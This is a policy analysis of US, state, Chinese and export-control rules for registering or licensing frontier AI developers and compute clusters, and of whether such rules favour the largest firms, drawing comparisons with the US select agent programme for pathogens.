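California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose information but not to register or seek approval. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

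New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act, as later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text appears to require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office does not appear to have the power to refuse a properly completed statement, so developers must give notice but do not need a license.

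Neither New York nor California requires an outside audit. CSIS reports that legislators removed a mandatory audit from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. California only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois does require outside review, under SB 315, the most recent of the three laws.

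In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main federal bill, H.R. 9925, contains a registration duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It grew out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026)).

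The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
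| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Register; publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

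The introduced text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", evidently a typo for 10²⁶, since 10 times 26 is only 260 operations. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, as does the original training run.

A company counts as large only if it passes both financial tests, which include its affiliates' money. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned $40 million in three years would not have to register. A profitable company that had spent $900 million would not have to either.

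Registration would begin a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company first counted as large if that came later. From then on, the company could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. It would have to give:

- its names and addresses;
- three points of contact;
- the owners of at least 5% of a private company, including former owners from the past five years, or of at least 50% of a public one.

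The company would renew the statement every year, or sooner if its details changed or a frontier model changed hands. Failing to file would cost $10,000 a day. The Commerce Department would publish a list of registered developers, but the bill gives it no power to reject a complete statement. Filing is therefore closer to the one-off declaration of select agents in 2002 than to the certificates that laboratories have needed since 2003. Unlike the registers researchers proposed in 2023 and 2024, this one would list companies but not their models, which developers would describe in separate public reports.

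The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, however weak that framework is. The licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. A very large developer would have 14 days to respond to the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response.

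Only the assessors would need a licence. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

An assessor could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, and for renewable periods of up to 90 days with a final one. Unlike a licence applicant, a company could proceed without approval unless the Secretary ordered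 it to stop.

The Commerce Department would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. This would keep the department from gradually extending the rules to smaller developers, but it also means that only Congress could extend them to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

ARI proposes covering more companies and giving the regulator more power. Its blueprint covers any company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, whatever its revenue. Companies would file their safety frameworks with a federal regulator, which would publish them in a catalogue. Government examiners would test the models, at least until there were enough independent assessors. The blueprint has no general approval step before release, but it would work much like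 a licence when a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, because the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they settled the dispute.

The FRONTIER Act is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from advanced developers, which matches the FRONTIER Act. There is no sign of a House vote on it since. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

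If it passed, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. That would displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, possibly including New York's filing duty.

### Is the 2026 federal framework a licence?

The Trump administration says its own system is voluntary. It created the system after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of an order that would keep such models from the public until they had "been proven safe". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

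Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was milder. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it invites developers to work with the government to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and to provide access to it before release. It rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

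Even so, the order created much of what a licensing system would need. It set up classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). By June, five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had separate agreements that let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their models before release.

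The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS says the controls blocked access for anyone who was not a US citizen. The Center for American Progress says they forced both models off the public market, presumably because Anthropic could not easily screen out foreign users.

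Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release. The administration finished its detailed framework for developers in early August but reportedly declined to publish it.

The Center for American Progress often opposes this administration, but its main examples don't depend on its politics. OpenAI itself announced that it had restricted the launch because officials asked it to. ARI goes further, writing that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but apart from the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, neither group describes any case in detail.

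The administration's description is legally correct, because a developer that refuses a request breaks no AI licensing law. But a company that has just seen the government restrict a rival's products has good reason to wait for permission, so the arrangement probably works as an approval system for at least some of the largest developers' releases. It lacks the protections that a select agent applicant has, such as published requirements and a certificate stating what the holder may do. It has also been much faster, since OpenAI waited 12 days for its go-ahead, while some laboratories have waited years for a certificate.

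The FRONTIER Act would restrict this practice by making the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could still act on other grounds, so the bill might not prevent every use of export controls.

On September 29 the White House added another voluntary measure, an accord between Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It commits participating companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, as Lau and colleagues report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord calls for audits, as Illinois does, but no law enforces it. The same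 day, Trump ordered that the term "Artificial Intelligence" be replaced with "Super Intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so newer federal documents may use the new term.

### Who must file, and when

The table covers filings with a government and marks the laws that mainly require publication or audits instead.

| Measure | Who must file | When | Approval needed? | Status in December 2026 |
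|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Companies with models above 10²⁶ operations or clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | No | Never adopted |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will | No | In force |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Before public launch, in practice | Yes, in practice | In force |
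| California SB 53 | Large developers send risk summaries; no registration | Regularly | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly a disclosure and audit law | – | No | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Large and very large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, after a starting period; then yearly | No, but Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency | Not passed |
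| June 2026 executive order | Nobody; the government invites developers of covered models to take part | Before release | Officially no; critics say yes in practice | In operation, with an unpublished framework |

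## Would registering AI developers favour the largest firms?

A register that only very large AI companies had to join would probably do little to protect them from newcomers. The pathogen rules raised costs for individual research groups, whereas most AI proposals start with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Registration is more likely to favour large firms if the government must approve each model, or if every developer that passes a fixed level of training compute must register, however small it is.

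### Where the rule starts

Suppose an AI rule costs every company a hypothetical $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget, 1% of a $1 billion budget and 50% of a $20 million budget. The two larger companies could easily absorb the cost, but the smallest would have to give up half its work or close. If the rule applies only to companies with budgets above $1 billion, the smallest pays nothing, so whether the rule favours large firms depends more on the threshold than on the size of the cost.

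*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. Its sample text would cover companies that spend over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A Michigan bill described by CSIS would set the threshold at $100 million of computing in 12 months. The table applies the same $10 million to the smallest company each proposal could cover.

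| Where the rule starts | Yearly spending of the smallest company covered | Share taken by $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion a year | $1 billion | 1% |
| FRONTIER Act: $1 billion over 36 months | about $333 million | 3% |
| Michigan H.B. 4668: $100 million of computing in 12 months | at least $100 million | up to 10% |
| No threshold | $20 million, for example | 50% |

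Select agent rules resemble the bottom row. CDC estimates that compliance costs $153,000 a year, which is 31% of the budget of a laboratory with $500,000. AI compliance would have to cost over $100 million a year to take the same share from the smallest company on the FRONTIER Act's register. Filing a statement, publishing a safety framework and hiring an auditor should cost far less.

The bill's timetable does favour incumbents. Under the House of Representatives text, companies that are already large when the bill becomes law get a year to comply, while one that reaches that size several years later gets 90 days. The newcomer could prepare early, because the spending test covers the previous three years, but there is no obvious reason to give newcomers less time.

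### Waiting for permission

Some laboratories waited more than two years for permission to hold a select agent. The FRONTIER Act's register could not cause such delays, because a company may go ahead once it has filed its statement and paid the fee.

A licence could force developers to wait for approval, and delay is especially harmful in a fast-moving field. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched its larger o1 model in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. A start-up that waited six months for approval might find its first model out of date before it sold anything. If it spent $5 million a month, it would also have spent $30 million by then. An established company could keep selling its previous model during the same wait.

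Developers would also have to return for approval when they update their models. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2024) asks how large an update must be before a developer has to apply again. The select agent programme faces the same problem, since most of its amendments arise from changes in the research. AI companies update their models so often that a strict rule could keep even a licensed developer waiting much of the time. Guha and colleagues describe a remedy that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is exploring for medical devices, in which the maker submits a plan for future changes and the original approval covers them.

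In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argued against requiring approval before release, which the Trump administration was then considering. He wrote that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost "much more easily than startups". He also expected developers to make their products more alike to satisfy the regulator, which would leave them fewer ways to compete. Lyons gave no cost figures, but his argument is sound for a licence that every developer needs.

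The informal system that followed has mainly delayed the leading developers. The known cases in June 2026 involved Anthropic and OpenAI, and no start-up has publicly reported a similar wait. That may be because officials were interested only in the most capable models. The same delay would still hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with several.

### Would AI staff need security checks?

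None of the main AI laws and bills requires government background checks on developers' staff. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they protect their model weights and enforce their own safety rules, but leaves employee vetting to them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company might fail to screen new employees who could sabotage its systems, a danger that rules about models would not address. The strictest option they describe, which they do not recommend, is the kind of oversight that nuclear power plants face, including security clearances for staff.

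The FBI check on pathogen researchers stops only about 20 people a year, which suggests that a simple criminal records check would exclude few people in AI. Restrictions on nationality could matter far more in AI. The select agent rules have never barred Chinese or Indian citizens as such, but the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 blocked everyone who was not a US citizen. If a similar rule applied to developers' staff, a large company could move its foreign researchers to other projects, but a start-up founded by two such researchers might never open.

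### Private money and a concentrated field

Federal grants drew newcomers into pathogen research even as costs rose. No public programme on a similar scale pays companies to enter frontier AI, so a newcomer has to raise money from private investors. Investors can plan for a known filing fee more easily than for an approval that might take anywhere from one to twenty months.

Plentiful investment could also hide a barrier to entry, as biodefence grants may have done in pathogen research. A rise in the number of AI developers during an investment boom will therefore be weak evidence that registration is harmless. A better test will be to compare companies just above and just below the registration threshold when money is scarce, because those above it should struggle more if compliance is a serious burden.

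Frontier AI was concentrated before anyone had to register. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find concentration at several levels of the AI supply chain and trace it to the structure of the technology. They argue for competition rules set in advance, which would address concentration more directly than exempting small companies from safety rules.

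With five to ten companies of equal size, the field's Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be between 0.10 and 0.20 even without registration. A high index after AI registration begins would therefore not prove that registration had concentrated the field. A single merger or failed product could also raise the index noticeably in a field this small.

### How thresholds change with time

A fixed compute threshold reaches smaller companies as computing becomes cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million to train. Suppose a training run of that size costs exactly $100 million today and the price of an operation halves every two years. Then:

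cost of reaching the threshold after t years = $100 million × (1/2)^(t/2)

After six years the training run costs $12.5 million, so annual compliance costs of $10 million would equal 80% of it, up from 10% at the start. A registration threshold of $100 million in spending would still exempt the company. But $100 million would by then buy eight times as much compute, so companies could train much larger models without registering.

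Inflation has a slower effect in the opposite direction. At 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, so an unchanged spending threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Regulators could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds to prevent this, but the increase would not be automatic.

The bill combines the two kinds of threshold. Cheaper computing alone would not force a small company to register, because the company would still have to meet the revenue and spending thresholds. But cheaper computing would bring more companies into the lowest tier, where the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million per violation per day, whether the developer is a start-up or Google. A court could impose less, but the risk alone could worry a company with $20 million.

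Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast that ten notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch's data and found only three, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about 15 more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. This list of three is very probably incomplete, since it has no models from Anthropic or Google. Epoch says some developers disclose too little for it to estimate their training compute directly.

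These are also counts of models, not companies. If 20 companies trained the 200 models, a register of companies would have 20 entries, or fewer if some did not meet the spending test.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting capable models fall below the threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, that training an image classifier to the same standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving roughly every 15 months. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a later example, OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly used too little compute to come under SB 1047.

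Training compute is also hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. A developer near the threshold could choose whichever answer kept it below. Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting their budgets among subsidiaries, but the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

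The main objection to a spending threshold is that a small company might build something dangerous. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies behind the frontier, and admit they don't have a very good answer for that case.

### Are the largest companies asking for protection?

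Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. They point mainly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* adds that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar appeal shortly afterwards.

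The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture. They argued that strict licensing would leave very few companies able to build the most advanced models, and that those companies could then dismiss outside critics as uninformed. Concentration would also create security risks, because thousands of apps built on one model would share its flaws. In return, they thought, licensing would delay the spread of any given capability by a few years at most.

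Guha and colleagues extend the warning to registration: "Onerous registration requirements for developing AI systems will concentrate development amongst large organizations." However, they expect more harm from licensing, and their warning is about "onerous" requirements, which a short annual form hardly is. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of their work, finds that many of the same concerns apply to disclosure and audits.

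Much of their evidence comes from other industries. One study they cite linked lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state would require licences in health care. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the occupations it covers. But a new doctor needs the same licence as an established one. The evidence is therefore relevant to rules that apply to every entrant, but much less so to a register that covers only the largest companies.

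Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could not meet a licence condition that required them to recall published weights or control how people use them. Guha and colleagues warn that burdening open developers would also slow public understanding of AI, much of which comes from those developers' work. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial change that requires a new public report. But an independent developer that gives its models away may never earn the $50 million that would require it to register.

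Supporters of entity-based rules answer the critics mainly by pointing to thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a high enough spending threshold would spare start-ups and "reduce regulatory pressures toward market concentration". They take no position on which duties the covered companies should have, so they do not defend licensing.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the economic theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups once supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans helped their business. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that large companies will join safety campaigners in backing rules that cost their rivals more. Its supporters accept that the companies may also sincerely share the campaigners' concerns. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that AI incumbents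 often write the rules themselves.

The companies' later behaviour fits this theory poorly. Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision within 15 months of calling regulation essential, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Industry also fought SB 1047, and its opposition helped remove the audit requirements in California and New York. CSIS reports that Anthropic designed its proposal for legislators so that it "applies only to the largest AI systems and developers", whereas a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would ask for a low threshold.

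A more plausible form of capture is that large companies are seeking weak rules more than barriers to entry. According to CSIS, the state laws that passed were modest and resembled what companies already did, while the strictest bills failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal law and has also retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments. Even weak rules could help large companies slightly, because a newcomer would have to copy procedures suited to a much larger organisation.

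### Entry under existing AI rules

China has the largest public count of AI services operating under something like a licence. The table uses the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It also uses two news reports of the agency's earlier announcements, Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). "Filed" services have been through the full national process, while "registered" services use a filed model and go through a simpler local procedure.

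| Two months of 2026 | Newly filed | Total filed | Newly registered | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

New services have kept appearing under China's filing system. The number of filed services has more than quadrupled since the end of 2024, when it was 302. New filings averaged about 35 a month from then until April 2026 and about 63 a month over the next six months.

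China's filing requirement may still favour large companies. The agency counts services, not companies, so one company with ten chatbots may account for ten filings. It gives no figures for refusals, abandoned applications or closed services, and its running total never falls. There is also no comparison with what would have happened without the rules, and Chinese companies had strong commercial reasons to launch AI products anyway.

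Registrations, the simpler category, more than tripled between the first and last periods in the table, while filings rose by 11%. Many newcomers are probably building on a model that someone else has already cleared, much as newcomers to pathogen research joined organisations that already had certificates. In both cases, entry can look healthy even though newcomers depend on incumbents.

Data on American medical devices cover a longer period. Makers need the FDA's permission to sell AI devices, yet the number it authorised rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023, according to Guha and colleagues. These figures count products too, and such devices usually perform one narrow task. Guha and colleagues also cite a study of high-risk medical devices in general, which found that new devices faced meaningful competition only from incumbents. This suggests that approvals can rise in an industry that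 remains difficult for outsiders to enter.

### Designing a register that newcomers can join

The easiest lesson to apply to AI is to tier the requirements, since the extra Tier 1 requirements do not seem to have led organisations to leave the select agent register after 2015. But the FRONTIER Act sets its tiers by how much money the company has, not by danger, as Tier 1 does for pathogens. Governor Newsom made a similar criticism of SB 1047 when he vetoed it, warning that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

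A regulator could have the power to bring a particular small developer under the rules on evidence of danger, as the European Commission can with models below its compute threshold. California considered a slower version, in which the attorney general would have needed the legislature's permission. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes restricting data for training biological AI models according to the danger it poses. The lowest of the paper's five levels has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data.

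Any rule that requires approval needs a deadline for the decision. CDC refused to set one for shipments, and without one applicants can wait years, as some did for certificates. But a deadline may also lead reviewers to accept less evidence. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to about ten months for standard applications in 2018, and researchers told NPR, cited by Guha and colleagues, that the agency may have saved time this way. Provisional approval, which CDC used in 2003, is a possible compromise.

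Governments can also pay part of the fixed cost, as the US government did with the regional biocontainment laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes government testing of frontier models as a first step. If the government charged less than the full price, a new developer would not have to compete with Google for the few independent assessors. Bloomfield and colleagues want public investment in secure computing facilities, where approved researchers could analyse sensitive data without removing it. Shared facilities need enough capacity, or newcomers will queue for them as they do for level 4 laboratories.

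Finally, the regulator should publish which developers join or leave the register, and why. The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to estimate how proposed AI rules would affect market entry and to review the rules regularly. The FRONTIER Act's public list of developers would let anyone compare the names from year to year. But the bill does not require the government to publish reasons for leaving, and the annual report to Congress would cover only safety incidents. If developers needed approval, the regulator should also publish the dates of each application and decision.

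Someone would also have to check the entries. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of American clinical trials in which almost 55% broke the federal reporting rules. Officials had avoided punishing anyone, although late reports can bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day. The Commerce Department could also record which companies train frontier models in the year between the bill's passage and the first registrations. Nobody kept a similar record of pathogen laboratories before 2002, which is why the effect of those rules on the number of laboratories is still uncertain.

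## Would registering compute favour the largest firms?

Requiring owners to report their large computing clusters would probably do little to keep newcomers out, because a small AI developer that rents its chips would have nothing to file. Requiring cloud providers to check their customers, or chip sellers to hold a licence, is more likely to favour large firms. Small cloud companies would suffer first, which could leave small developers with fewer places to rent from.

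### Reports, customer checks and licences

"Registering compute" can mean three things. Cluster reporting, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, requires the owner of a large computing cluster to report it to the government. Customer checks require a cloud provider, which rents out computing power over the internet, to identify its customers and report some of them. A chip licence permits the sale of advanced chips to certain buyers or places.

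Cluster reporting is a form of notice, while a chip licence is a form of approval. A customer check can also work like approval, because a provider can refuse to rent to a customer it has doubts about.

One American rule already combines checks and licences. Since 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and name any intended cloud users in China and several other countries. The total processing power exported also can't exceed half of that shipped to US customers, which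 protects American buyers of every size against a shortage.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could generally rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap.

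Suppose a Norwegian company wants to buy 2,000 advanced chips and rent them out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains most of the steps:

1. The seller looks into who will use the chips. It may need a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will serve companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
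2. The seller compares the computing power going to those companies with a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres that work together as a single network count as one.
3. Above the threshold, the seller must apply for a licence, and BIS decides each case individually.
4. If the data centre passes the threshold later by taking on Chinese customers, whoever then has the chips must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

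Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. This exemption mainly helps large Chinese retail and social media companies, and does not help a Chinese start-up that wants to train a language model.

The threshold is low, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100s, while the 2024 reporting proposal started at about 100,000 H100s. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. A data centre with no Chinese customers never reaches the new threshold, however large it is, but its operator still has to know who its customers are.

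The rule favours some firms most clearly in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. Chip sales to any buyer there now need a licence, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Amazon can expand in Malaysia without a licence, provided the exporter files the required reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. A small American cloud company gets the same exemption, so the advantage depends on nationality rather than size. It will still often help the largest firms, because most of the biggest cloud companies are American.

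### Why did pathogen transfers halve?

The closest parallel in the pathogen rules is the requirement to get approval for each transfer of a select agent. The Federal Select Agent Program approved half as many transfers in 2024 as in 2015.

| Approved transfers | 2015 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By CDC | 337 | 137 | −59% |
| By the Department of Agriculture | 126 | 94 | −25% |
| Total | 463 | 231 | −50% |
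| Per registered organisation | 1.6 | 1.0 | −37% |

The drop in registered organisations explains about two-fifths of the fall in transfers. If transfers had fallen only in proportion to the number of organisations, there would have been 366 in 2024, which leaves a further fall of 135 to explain.

A decline in research probably doesn't explain all of those. The number of people with access to select agents fell by only 8% between 2016 and 2024, though not all of them are researchers. Changes to the list don't explain much either, because the January 2025 removals came after these counts. The higher toxin limits of 2017 may have meant that some small shipments no longer needed approval, which would fit the larger fall at CDC, the agency that regulates toxins.

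Starting the comparison in 2015 probably exaggerates the decline. That year 27 organisations left the register, compared with three in 2024, and some may have transferred their agents to other organisations as they left. If each of the 27 had sent out two shipments, they would account for 54 of the 463.

Less sharing therefore probably contributed, but officials did not necessarily block it. The programme's report doesn't give the number of refusals. Organisations themselves cancelled 47 of the 231 transfers approved in 2024, and the report doesn't explain why.

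Laboratories may also have less need to share, because one that already has a strain can grow more of it for years. In 2024, at most 67 of the 230 registered organisations were due to receive an approved transfer. Anthrax and plague are among the most commonly registered agents, but only four of that year's approved transfers included anthrax bacteria, not counting the separately listed Pasteur strain, and only two included plague bacteria.

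Holders of existing stocks have an advantage, since a newcomer needs at least one shipment and existing holders may need none. Whether the advantage grew after 2015 is unknown, and nobody has published how often holders turn down requests. The government could at least compare recipients' registration dates with their shipment dates to see how many transfers went to new organisations.

### Chips are easier to count

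A pathogen laboratory may need a supplier only once, because it can grow a permanent stock from a single vial. New samples also come from nature. In 2024, laboratories reported finding the bacterium that causes tularaemia 214 times and the one that causes plague 12 times. An AI developer, by contrast, has to buy or rent more computing power whenever it expands, so a chip licence can restrict a newcomer each time.

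Few companies design advanced chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates who owns the world's AI computing power by tracking chips from five of them: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. A government could start a register of large clusters from these companies' sales records, without sending forms to thousands of small owners. This would give it a baseline, which pathogen regulators never had.

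Sales records would still miss some chips. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave out chips smuggled into China, and they show which company owns a chip but not where it is. Small sites are also hard to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) mostly covers sites planned to reach at least 100 megawatts, but 750 H100s need only roughly one megawatt. A register with the November rule's threshold would therefore depend on owners reporting themselves.

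Old chips also protect an incumbent for less time than old pathogen strains do. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a record-breaking cluster would have about 3% of the computing power of the largest one three years later. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. Such an exemption helps incumbents, but they must keep buying chips to stay at the frontier, and new purchases fall under the current rules.

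### Who owns the large clusters?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Even if the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 0.115, about 20 times the minimum calculated earlier for select agent research. The United States had no register of clusters in those years, so registration can't have caused this concentration.

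The largest sites in November 2026 show how often the owner and the main user are different companies.

| Site | Computing power supply | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts | Oracle | OpenAI |

These are estimates, and about four in five of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

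Even the leading developers normally rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million, and that both owned very little of this hardware. Together they accounted for nearly half the computing power used by the five developers in the estimate. Reporting by cluster owners would exempt both companies from filing, along with start-ups, so it can't replace a register of developers.

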